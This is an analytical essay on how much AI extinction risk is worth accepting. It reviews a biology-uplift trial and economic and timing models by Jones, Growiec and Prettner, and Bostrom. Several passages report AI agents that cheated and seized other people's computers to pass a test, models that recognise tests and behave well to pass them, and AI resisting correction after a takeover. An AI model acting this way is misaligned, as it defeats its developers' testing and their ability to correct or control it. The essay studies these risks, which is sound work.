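Experiments can test part of the danger from misuse. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and of a kind used in gene therapy. Half the participants had only the internet, and the other half also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters turned off.

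Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

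So few people finished the core tasks that even if AI had doubled the odds of completing them, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The result still counts against the idea that AI in mid-2025 could turn a beginner into a virologist within weeks. It is weak evidence about trained biologists, who can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions.

The models in the trial are also out of date, the newest having come out in August 2025. Participants struggled partly because the AI often gave them wrong DNA sequences and materials, and models have since become much better at biology, as the abilities of Claude Mythos 5 show. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. However, the trial supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

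### Why sceptics expect much less

Many sceptics doubt that AI's skill on a computer will lead to harm in the physical world, and the biology trial supports their doubt. Laboratory work requires practical skill, equipment and time. But this argument does not apply to cyberattacks, which need no laboratory, and it weakens as models learn to guide people through practical work or operate automated equipment.

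LeCun and others also argue that intelligence does not bring a desire for power. One Delphi participant wrote that any harm would come from human values built into a model, not from goals of its own. But an AI may not need to desire power for its own sake to do harm. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents seized control of other people's computers with no apparent desire for power beyond what would help them pass the test. An AI with a more ambitious task would have more reasons to do the same.

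Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect smaller disasters to frighten governments into action long before a tenth of humanity dies. OpenAI's response to the attack gives this view some support, since the company locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed its most advanced training runs. But a warning helps only if people notice it and have time to respond. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress would leave less time, and a released pathogen could spread before anyone knew that AI had played a part.

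Killing everyone is also much harder than killing many people, since some live in remote places and others would take shelter. This is a good reason to think extinction is much less likely than catastrophe, at least in the near future. It is a weaker reason to doubt a permanent loss of human control, which would not require killing the last survivors.

Together these arguments make it hard to defend a high chance of extinction within five years, but they do not justify LeCun's figure of less than 1 in 10,000. Anyone that confident would have to be almost certain that developers will keep control of systems far more capable than today's, even though OpenAI took more than a week to discover that its agents had attacked another company.

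### What the evidence can support

The Hugging Face attack shows that agents can coordinate against their developer's intentions, which is reason enough to contain and monitor them better. We can't tell from it how often this leads to disaster, because nobody has counted the comparable tests that ended without incident. The biology trial measures one route to misuse for one generation of models, so developers would need to repeat it as models improve.

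The Delphi study is more useful for identifying the most serious dangers than for estimating their probabilities. It points to misuse, loss of control and concentrated power, which deserve attention even if the true probabilities are several times lower than its estimates. The forecasts from 2022 and 2026 suggest an overall chance of roughly 2% to 12% that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. Extinction should be less likely than that, but nobody can reliably calculate by how much.

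If a delay caused 6.2 million deaths, it would have to cut extinction risk by 0.08 percentage points to make up for them, a change too small for any survey or forecast to detect. It makes more sense to judge the cut as a share of the total risk. The delay would need to remove less than a hundredth of the risk if the chance of extinction is 10%, about a twelfth if it is 1%, and nearly four fifths if it is 0.1%.

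## How much risk would faster growth justify?

Delaying AI would also cost people income. If AI made economies grow several times faster, everyone alive could soon be much richer, and that might be worth some danger. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculates how large a risk of extinction the extra income could justify. His answers range from one in three to none, depending on how deadly AI is and how much people gain from more money once they are rich.

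### When to switch the AI off

Jones imagines a planner who cares equally about everyone and can run AI for any number of years, T. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and each year there is a chance δ that everyone dies. When the planner switches it off, the growth and the danger end, and if people have survived, they keep the level of consumption they have reached. To keep the math simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger from the T years arrive at once.

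After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT). Let u(c) be the utility (well-being) a person gets from a year of consuming c, with death counted as zero. The planner chooses T to maximise

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

Running AI for one more year raises consumption by g × c. Each extra dollar is worth u′(c), so the gain is g × c × u′(c). The expected loss is δ × u(c), the chance of extinction times everything a person would lose. The planner stops when the two are equal, which happens when

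u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Population size and the discount rate cancel because they multiply the gain and the loss equally.

Jones derives the value of a year of life from the value of a statistical life. If the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left is worth $10 million, each year is worth $250,000, or about six times the average American's yearly consumption of $40,000. Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year, five times the long-run US rate. If the annual extinction risk is 1%, one more year of AI raises consumption by 10%, while the expected loss is 1% of the value of a year of life, or about 6% of yearly consumption, so the planner goes ahead. At a 2% risk, the expected loss rises to 12%, and the planner never starts. The break-even risk is 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year.

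At the 1% risk, the planner does eventually stop, because a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption as people get richer. The planner stops once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, up from six. How soon that happens depends on risk aversion (γ), which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| Risk aversion | Years of AI if δ = 1% | Consumption at the end | Total extinction risk | Years of AI if δ = 2% |
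|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% | 0 |

With log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If c is consumption relative to today's, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln c. It reaches 10 when ln c = 4, which requires a 55-fold rise in consumption and takes 40 years. Humanity has a 67% chance (e^(−0.4)) of surviving those 40 years. With risk aversion of 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 after consumption rises by only 57%.

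Jones calls the 1% and 2% figures "completely made up", so it matters how the rule behaves at other values. With risk aversion of 2, the rule never permits a total risk above about 5.5%, whatever the growth rate and the annual risk. The planner runs a safer AI for longer. At an annual risk of 0.2%, for instance, the planner accepts 20 years and a total risk of 4%. Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel imply roughly that annual risk up to 2050 if progress is fast, but they are for the death of a tenth of humanity, so the risk of extinction should be lower. With log utility, the total risk permitted can reach 63%.

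Jones's growth assumptions favor running AI for longer. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, infer from current AI investment that long-run growth will average about 7% a year. At that rate and a 1% annual risk, the planner with log utility would stop using AI after 14 years instead of 40. Jones also assumes that growth ends when the AI is shut off. Tom Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, a forum post named after Jones's paper, lets the economy keep growing at 2% without AI. For risk aversion of almost exactly 1, this shortens the time AI is used from 37 years to 15 and cuts the total risk from about 31% to 14%.

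### Why extra wealth is worth so little risk

With risk aversion of 2, a year at today's average consumption has a utility of 6 in Jones's units. Doubling consumption raises that to 6.5, doubling it again raises it to 6.75, and infinite consumption would raise it to 7. Infinite consumption would therefore increase utility by only a sixth, while extinction would reduce it to zero. A gamble between the two would break even at a one-in-seven chance of immediate extinction, about 14%.

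The limit is lower than this because living standards would keep rising without AI. In a second version of the model, Jones compares a one-time decision to adopt AI with growing at 2% a year without it. At his discount rate, ordinary growth delivers half the benefit of infinite wealth, so the acceptable risk for AI that brought infinite wealth halves to 7.1%. AI that raised growth to 10% would justify a risk of 4.9%. The two figures are close because 10% growth would soon make everyone "as rich as Bill Gates," as Jones told Stanford GSB Insights (2024), and more wealth would then add little benefit.

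Because log utility has no ceiling, a planner with log utility would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption, a result Jones finds unappealing. Most estimates of individual risk aversion are above 1, which supports the more cautious rows of the table. But economists get these estimates from ordinary choices, such as how people save, and nobody knows whether the estimates also describe how people feel about the end of humanity.

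### Why longer lives reverse the caution

The acceptable risk rises sharply if AI also lets people live longer. In Jones's second model, 1% of people die each year without AI, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. He then supposes that AI halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy. The table shows the highest one-time extinction risk at which the planner would still adopt AI.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
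|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Extra dollars add less and less to well-being, but a second century of life may be about as good as the first. This difference accounts for most of the increase in the table. Jones discounts future well-being by 1% a year, and a 1% death rate reduces it by another 1% a year, so a steady stream of well-being is worth 1/0.02 = 50 times its yearly amount. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67 times. The planner could accept a 25% chance of losing everything in exchange for that gain and still expect 50 times the yearly amount.

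The effect of discounting the future less depends on whether AI also extends lives. With a discount rate close to zero and risk aversion of 2, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because there is more future to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because all those future people would live longer too. Bostrom's timing model, which makes an even stronger assumption about longer lives, favours speed for a similar reason.

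These high limits depend on AI halving the death rate at once, a reduction that no AI is close to achieving and ordinary medicine would never match. They also assume that Jones's planner must take the AI as it is or go without it forever. If waiting would make AI safer, the planner would be weighing the risk against a delay of some years in getting longer lives, which is a much smaller loss than never getting them.

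### How much is a year of life worth?

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a similar model but reach a far more cautious result when risk aversion is above 1. They compare an economy run by people, growing at 1.75% a year, with one taken over by AI, growing at up to 40%. The AI may have the wrong goals and kill everyone immediately. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, their planner would accept a 45% risk of this with log utility, but only 0.28% with risk aversion of 1.5 and about 0.001% with risk aversion of 2. If the risk can't be brought that low, the planner prefers not to develop the AI.

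With log utility, Jones's limits are similar to Growiec and Prettner's. At risk aversion of 2, his limit of 4.9% is thousands of times higher than theirs, mainly because his model puts a much lower value on a year of life. Growiec and Prettner set utility at zero for someone who can barely survive, and they don't adjust it to match what people pay for safety. Their results are consistent with average consumption of about 47,000 times the survival minimum. With risk aversion of 1.5, that makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Using Jones's value in the same comparison raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. Their near-zero limits are therefore not good evidence for giving up AI, but they do show how much any such limit depends on the value of a year of life, which economists estimate from small, everyday risks.

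Their case for spending on safety is more robust. Even a planner with log utility, who would accept a very large risk to get the AI, would spend a great deal to reduce that risk.

Growiec and Prettner also consider that an AI could begin with good goals but resist correction when people discover a mistake in them, and so cause extinction decades after taking over. With risk aversion of 1.5, their planner would accept a 1.2% chance of this happening after 50 years, about four times the limit for immediate extinction. Later extinction counts for less largely because the planner discounts the future.

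### When nobody knows the risk

Jones's planner knows the annual risk exactly. Suppose instead that the risk is equally likely to be 0.5% or 3%. The average, 1.75%, is just above the break-even point, so a planner with risk aversion of 2 who had to decide today would not run the AI. If a few years of research showed that the true figure was 0.5%, the same planner would run it for 11 years. The option to wait for such research is therefore valuable, and a planner who starts at once gives it up.

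In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study this kind of learning for a technology that many industries could adopt and criminals could misuse. The best policy is usually to adopt it slowly at first and faster later, as society learns how harmful it is. The reason to start slowly is that damage can be lasting. If it were easy to undo, industries could stop using the technology when problems appeared, and there would be little reason to hold back. In their model, faster improvement in the technology can call for slower adoption, since a more powerful technology does more harm when things go wrong. The model deals with ordinary damage, which people can observe and learn from. Nobody can learn from an extinction, so evidence about the worst risks must come from tests and smaller failures.

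Waiting could also lower the risk. Houlden models a six-month pause that cuts the annual risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, with AI then raising growth to 30%. The pause made people better off only when risk aversion was low and either the discount rate was low or the pause cut the risk to 0.9%. Houlden then let the planner choose the length of the pause, with the risk falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. The results table showed few cases in which any pause was worthwhile. But in August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code, which had compared only similar pause lengths and missed better options among very different ones. The corrected code finds more cases in which a pause is worthwhile, so the original table, which is still in the post, is wrong to show that such cases are rare.

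Houlden assumed a rate of safety improvement that nobody has measured. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats that rate as uncertain. In his model, a company divides its computing power between customers, stronger models and safety research. He takes his numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose example puts the chance of an irreversible loss of control at 75% over 18 months of full-speed development. A regulator wants to keep the risk near 1% a month and delay no advance by more than a year. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the example implies, no policy can do both. If it is somewhat more productive than that, the company could spend up to a year on safety and then follow its original development path. Because its computing power would have grown by then, the company could keep using much more of it for safety. The risk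 would fall to 8%, and customers would lose 13% of the value of five years' service.

Gan's percentages are no more reliable than the 75% they start from. But in both his model and Houlden's, a delay is worthwhile only if safety improves fast enough while it lasts.

### Could faster growth be safer?

In Jones's model, switching AI off makes the world perfectly safe, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start from a world that is already dangerous. If humanity must spend 40 years passing through a stage of technology with an extinction risk of 0.5% a year, the total risk is about 18%. Developing technology twice as fast would shorten the stage to 20 years and reduce the total risk to about 10%. Stopping halfway would be the worst choice, because the risk would then continue forever.

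Growth can also make people more willing to pay for safety, since a rich society loses little by giving up some consumption and has more to protect. The diminishing returns that made Jones's planner cautious thus favour growth here. Risk may rise as dangerous technologies arrive and then fall as people spend more on controlling them, and faster growth brings the safer period forward. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high.

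This argument concerns technology as a whole, and it depends on dangerous and protective technologies speeding up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if only the dangerous technology speeds up, while safety measures improve at their own pace, the chance of long-term survival can fall to zero. Frontier AI looks closer to this case, since alignment already lags behind capabilities. A commenter on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* raises a related argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development. He argues that the work of building unsafe AI can be divided among more people and computers than the work of building safe AI, so extra resources would speed up unsafe AI more.

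The argument is also weaker if the danger comes from each step forward rather than from the time spent at each level. If every new generation of AI carries its own chance of disaster, going faster brings those risks closer together without changing their total. The total rises if developers have less time to learn from one generation before the next. Trammell and Aschenbrenner still give a good reason to doubt that a permanent halt is safe, and to speed up protective technologies such as vaccines. They give much less reason to speed up frontier AI on its own.

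### Rival developers and unequal gains

Competing developers, rather than a single planner, decide when to deploy AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a planner with two developers who would both suffer from a disaster that either one caused. Suppose deployment costs $1 billion and has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that costs each developer $10 billion. The planner counts both losses and waits until success is worth at least (1 + 0.1 × 20)/0.9, or $3.3 billion. A developer who counts only its own loss would go ahead at $2.2 billion, and both deploy even earlier because they fear coming second. Growiec and Prettner add that the few people who make these decisions seem unusually willing to take such risks. We can still use Jones's rule to work out what would be best, but developers left to themselves will probably take more risk than it allows.

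Poorer people have good reason to accept more risk for faster growth, provided that the growth reaches them. With risk aversion of 2, a year of life is worth six years' consumption to the average American, 2.5 to someone who consumes half as much, and 13 to someone who consumes twice as much. If AI gave all three 10% growth, the break-even risk would be 4% a year for the poorer person, 1.7% for the average American and 0.8% for the richer person. But if most of the gains went to the owners of AI and the poorer person's income grew by only 2% a year, that person's break-even risk would fall from 4% to 0.8%. Advocates of speed who point to global poverty therefore need to show that the poor would get a large share of the gains.

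Setting the utility of death at zero does not by itself affect the result, because Jones bases the gap in utility between life and death on what people pay for safety. His assumption that extinction is no worse than the same number of separate deaths is more questionable. Many people think it is worse, because it also ends everything that people have built and hoped to pass on. If it were twice as bad as Jones assumes, the loss would be worth 12 years' consumption instead of six, and the planner would reject even the AI with a 1% annual risk.

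Jones's account of the benefits is just as incomplete. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) objects that consumption and survival leave out much of what makes a life good. An AI that made everyone rich but left them with no say in how they lived would count as a complete success in Jones's model.

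## How long is it worth waiting for safer AI?

Unlike Jones's planner, developers and governments can delay AI to make it safer, but people will keep dying of disease and old age in the meantime. The philosopher Bostrom has tried to work out how long they should wait. He compares humanity to a patient with heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The operation could kill the patient at once, but the disease will kill the patient eventually, and a more skilful surgeon may become available later. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which leaves out future generations.

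### Launching now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, since world life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. That gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

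(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97%.

When a reader took this to mean that a 97% risk would be acceptable, Bostrom replied that this reading could be highly misleading. The calculation shows only that average life expectancy rises as long as the risk is below that level. It treats a 3% chance of living 1,400 years as slightly better than 40 years for certain, and few people would make that trade. The 97% figure also depends on the assumption of a 1,400-year life. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the break-even risk would be 33%.

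### When another year of waiting stops paying

A simplified version of Bostrom's timing model shows how the trade-off works. Suppose all that matters to people is living to see a successful launch, because the years before it are few compared with the centuries after it. People die at a yearly rate m, and the risk that a launch kills everyone starts at p₀ and falls at a relative rate k. After a wait of t years, a person's chance of reaching a successful launch is

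e^(−mt) × (1 − p₀e^(−kt)).

If the current risk is p, waiting one more year costs about m × (1 − p), the chance of dying first multiplied by the chance that the launch would have worked. The year also lowers the risk by about k × p. The cost and the gain are equal when

p = m/(m + k).

At any higher risk it pays to wait, and at any lower risk it pays to launch.

If m = 2.5% (Bostrom's figure, 1/40) and k = 20%, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 0.025/0.225, or about 11%. If the risk starts at 20%, that takes ln(0.20/0.111)/0.2 = 2.9 years.

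| Relative fall in risk (k) | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 5% | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 56% | None | None | None |
| 5% a year | 33% | None | None | 8.1 years |
| 10% a year | 20% | None | None | 9.2 years |
| 20% a year | 11% | None | 2.9 years | 7.5 years |
| 50% a year | 4.8% | 1 month | 2.9 years | 4.7 years |

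The longest waits are justified when safety improves at a moderate rate. When it improves very slowly, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and when it improves very fast, the work is soon done.

Waiting somewhat too long does people little harm in this model. In the worked example, the optimal wait of 2.9 years raises a person's chance of living to see a successful launch from 80% to 82.6%. A five-year wait would still give 81.8%, and the extinction risk at launch would be 7% instead of 11%. People would be worse off than with an immediate launch only after a wait of nearly seven years.

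Bostrom also counts the years lived before launch and the deaths that still occur after it. The best risk at which to launch then becomes (m − m₁)/(m + k), where m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch. In the example, this lengthens the wait only from 2.9 years to 3.1. A life after launch longer than 1,400 years would hardly change the answer, because even an infinite life would not justify launching at a risk above 11%.

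A simple model of AGI deployment from 2021, which Bostrom cites, leads to the same formula, but the goal is to maximise humanity's chance of survival. Here m is the yearly chance that something other than AI wipes out humanity. If that chance is 0.1%, and everything else in the example stays the same, the best time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to 0.5%, after more than 18 years. The wait is six times as long because the loss to avoid is now human extinction rather than one person's death.

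Even for people alive today, an annual death rate of 2.5% is too high for judging short waits. It gives the right average lifespan but spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people die old. Less than 0.8% of the world's people now die each year. With that rate, the best level of risk at which to launch in the example falls to about 4%, and the wait grows to roughly eight years, or a little less because people age while they wait. Most of Bostrom's waiting times assume the 2.5% rate, so his waits of a few years are probably too short, even on his own view of whose interests count.

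### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds assumptions about what people value, and each row of the table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. The waits are his, and the break-even risks follow from his formulas.

| Assumption added | Break-even risk, now or never | Wait if risk is 20% and falls 10% a year | Wait if risk is 50% and falls 10% a year | Wait if risk is 50% and falls 1% a year |
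|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | None |
| Later years count 3% less per year | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years | None |
| People are averse to gambling with years of life | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting has the largest effect on the break-even risk. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years people can now expect are worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the current one, rather than 35 times as much, and the break-even risk drops from 97% to 44%.

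If life after launch is much better than life now, people have more to gain and should launch sooner. Discounting the future can then favour speed, because impatient people dislike waiting for the better life. But once life after launch is good enough, making it a thousand times better hardly changes the best launch date, because almost all that matters is surviving to reach it.

Bostrom applies risk aversion to years of life, whereas Jones's model applied it to consumption. Few people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. Bostrom uses a degree of risk aversion typical of health economics, which makes an extra decade worth less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. This makes the waits longer again, though usually not by much.

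The best date also differs from person to person. If risk starts at 20% and falls at the worked example's 20% rate, someone with a 10% chance of dying this year should want an immediate launch, while a healthy 20-year-old would do best to wait more than 15 years. Poor and unhappy people have less to lose and more to gain, so Bostrom concludes that giving priority to the worst off shortens the wait. The wait would be considerably longer if we favoured the young on the grounds that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years. Bostrom rejects this view because old age would no longer bring illness and decline. He adds that old people value their lives even now. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

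The argument from priority works only if the benefits reach the people who need them. One reader of the paper asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got to live 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours.

### Why a pause may work best late

Bostrom doubts that safety will improve at a steady rate. Before AGI exists, researchers must work on weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once they have it, they can run it in confinement, probe it for failures, change it and use it to speed up their research. They will solve the easiest problems first, so progress will later slow.

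In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the system exists, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the next five years and 2% a year after that. A 20% risk would drop to 14% in under four months and to about 10% after 1.3 years, but another five years would bring it down only to 8%. The best pause is 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more.

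These pauses end exactly when the assumed rate of progress drops. The scenario therefore shows what a planner should do if most progress comes early, but it provides no evidence that progress will follow that pattern.

If the planner can also speed up the work before AGI exists, doing so is often worthwhile. Suppose AGI is five years away, the risk is 20%, and safety would improve by only 5% a year until then. The best plan would be to build the system immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years, launching 3.7 years ahead of schedule. If the risk started at 80%, the planner would not speed up the work at all and would pause for 2.2 years at the end. Bostrom's advice, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then take time before launching it.

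There is some evidence for pausing after a powerful AI is built and before it is launched. OpenAI studied the agents that attacked Hugging Face and found that its own training had reinforced their cheating. It could hardly have learned this from a weaker model that didn't cheat. The case for building the AI quickly is weaker, because Bostrom's main model assumes that the AI can do no harm until launch. The Hugging Face agents did their damage while OpenAI was still testing them, and a dangerous system might also escape from its developer or be stolen. Bostrom does consider that AI at or near the level of AGI could make the world more dangerous before launch, for example by spreading the ability to make bioweapons. When he doubles the death rate from the moment AGI exists, the best pauses generally become shorter.

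Suppose merely having the system carried a 5% chance of catastrophe each year until a successful launch ended the danger. The loss from each year of pausing would then be 7.5%, instead of 2.5% as in the worked example, and a 20% risk would no longer justify any pause. A developer in that position would be right to launch quickly, but it would have been wiser to reach that position later, with better containment.

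Bostrom also notes that any lead among today's developers is a few months, so a leader that took a late pause of 1.3 years on its own would lose its lead. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

### Letting test results set the date

A developer who doesn't know how dangerous a system is can do better by testing it along the way than by choosing a launch date in advance. In Bostrom's version with testing, the starting risk could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely. The developer runs a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time, so very dangerous systems tend to fail repeatedly, while fairly safe ones mostly pass. After each test, the developer updates its estimate of the risk and decides whether to launch or keep working.

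Test results can greatly change the estimated risk of a new system, but setting a fixed date means treating systems alike whether they pass or fail. Suppose a system is equally likely to carry a 5% or a 50% risk, so the average is 27.5%. If it passes three tests, the chance that it is the safer kind rises to 87% and the average risk falls to 11%. If it fails the first test, the chance that it is the dangerous kind rises to 91% and the average risk rises to 46%.

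In Bostrom's first scenario, the best fixed pause is 3.9 years. When tests guide the length of the pause, it averages about five years, ranging from 1.4 years for the safest systems to 8.9 for the most dangerous. The average risk at launch falls from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another scenario, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 but slightly increases the risk. Testing improves the expected result in all eight scenarios, but by less than 4% in each.

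In the model, tests are weak, but a dangerous system never recognises a test and behaves well to pass it. Real AI systems can increasingly tell tests from ordinary use. If the dangerous system in the two-system case passed 90% of its tests instead of 50%, three passes would raise the chance that the tested system was the safer kind only from 50% to 54%. Tests are also useless if the developer will launch regardless of the results, as Bostrom points out.

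### What Bostrom's critics say

Bostrom posted the paper on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, and many readers objected that it ignores future people. One argued that the same reasoning would have led every earlier generation to risk humanity's future for a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that he does not think the person-affecting view is correct on its own, but that it deserves separate study because it may be part of a more plausible view. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on the distant future. His critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction as long as everyone now alive has a happy life.

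The critic has the stronger argument, because even modest concern for later generations greatly changes the result. Another reader rebuilt Bostrom's basic model and supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. With a 20% extinction risk that falls by 10% a year, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the extinction risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. An impersonal view, which gives future lives full weight, can justify much longer delays.

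Several readers thought the paper was too optimistic about AI extending life, or too pessimistic about other ways of extending it. Bostrom conceded that he had picked the 1,400-year figure somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of risk. The exact figure has little effect on how long to wait as long as it is large, but a small gain in lifespan would justify a longer wait. If AI extended remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the wait in the worked example would grow from about three years to more than eight.

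Advances in ordinary medicine could also reduce the number of people who die while waiting. In Bostrom's example, the rate of age-related decline falls by 90% within five years, and a fifty-year wait would then lose fewer lives than a ten-year wait would now. He models the effect of such a fall but never estimates how likely it is. When a reader raised the point, he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. He also suggested that AI short of superintelligence might bring such progress, which he saw as another reason to pause late.

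Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that counting years of life leaves out much of what people want, including happy lives for their children and a world that does not end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting, while concern for ageing parents favours speed, and the two roughly cancel out. That may be true among people now alive, but many people also hope for grandchildren who don't exist yet, which adds a reason to wait that concern for parents doesn't offset.

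The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that ordinary people think in these terms. He expects that most people, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd and refuse even 1%. He also faults Bostrom for leaving out consent, which a surgeon would need from a patient. Bostrom had told Kulveit that one can study the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it.

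Superintelligence could also leave people worse off than dead, for example under a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. One reader thought this was likely if powerful people kept control of the AI for themselves. Bostrom's calculation leaves out such outcomes. If a failed launch brought 1,400 years as bad as the years after a successful launch are good, the break-even risk in the now-or-never case would fall from 97% to 49%.

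Kulveit also predicted that people would quote the paper in favour of acceleration and leave out its qualifications. Bostrom called this plausible and said he wasn't especially good at staying on message. He had asked readers at the top of his post not to fixate on the numbers, and the paper states that its analysis does not by itself support any policy. But the paper's conclusion calls surgery the appropriate analogy without adding that this is true only if future people don't count.

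Haggstrom worries that policymakers will take Bostrom's results literally, and his own summary shows how easy it is to leave out the conditions behind them. He writes that immediate launch is sometimes best even at a 95% risk. In Bostrom's basic table, this is true only if safety never improves and a year of life in the distant future counts as much as one now. With a 3% discount rate and no safety progress, Bostrom's answer at that risk is never to launch.

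### Inputs that nobody can measure

The present death rate is the only quantity in the model that is well known. The starting risk is the chance that a system nobody has built will kill everyone when someone launches it. Existing forecasts of AI catastrophe cover other events, such as the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100, and already assume some safety work. Nobody knows how long or how good life would be after a successful launch, or how soon other medicine could slow ageing.

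The best length of wait depends heavily on how fast waiting reduces the risk, which is the hardest input to estimate. With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait in the simplified model is zero if the risk falls by 2% a year and more than nine years if it falls by 10%. Researchers can measure how often an AI model cheats or deceives in tests, but they don't know how a drop in that rate would change the chance of extinction, especially if the model has learned to recognise the tests.

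How quickly the risk falls also depends on what developers do while they wait. It may fall quickly if they spend a pause on better alignment and containment. If they keep training stronger models by the same methods, the risk may even rise, as complex cheating did during one of OpenAI's training runs.

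## Whose interests count, and who may accept the risk?

Bostrom's timing model leaves out everyone who is not yet alive. More than 20 years earlier, in *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), he counted them and advised putting safety far ahead of speed. That paper starts from the number of people who could live if humanity settled the galaxies around ours. The Virgo Supercluster holds about 10¹³ stars. If 10 billion people lived around each, more than 10 trillion potential lives would be lost for every second of delay in settling it.

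### Why a tiny cut in risk can outweigh a long delay

Delaying progress loses only the years of the delay, while extinction loses the whole future, so reducing the risk of extinction can matter more than speed. Suppose that humanity, if it survives, will have 1 billion good years, each worth as much as any other. A one-year delay loses one of those years. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point gains 1% of a billion years, or 10 million years on average, so it would be worth a delay of up to 10 million years. Bostrom gives "over 10 million years", because galaxies last for billions.

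The argument holds even if humanity never settles other galaxies. If humanity stayed on Earth for another million years, reducing the risk by one percentage point would still be worth a delay of 10,000 years, even if the years spent waiting were worth nothing. But the argument depends on counting later lives as much as present ones. If well-being counts for 1% less with each year that passes, a one-year delay reduces the value of the future by about 1%, so reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of only about one year. Utilitarians usually reject such discounting because they think pain in 2300 is as bad as pain now.

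Nobody should read the 10 million years as advice to wait that long. If nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers carried an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, ten years of waiting would use up the whole percentage point. The figure shows how little the lost time matters by itself on this view. (Many later writers use "astronomical waste" for what extinction would destroy, as EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* points out, although Bostrom coined it for the cost of delay.)

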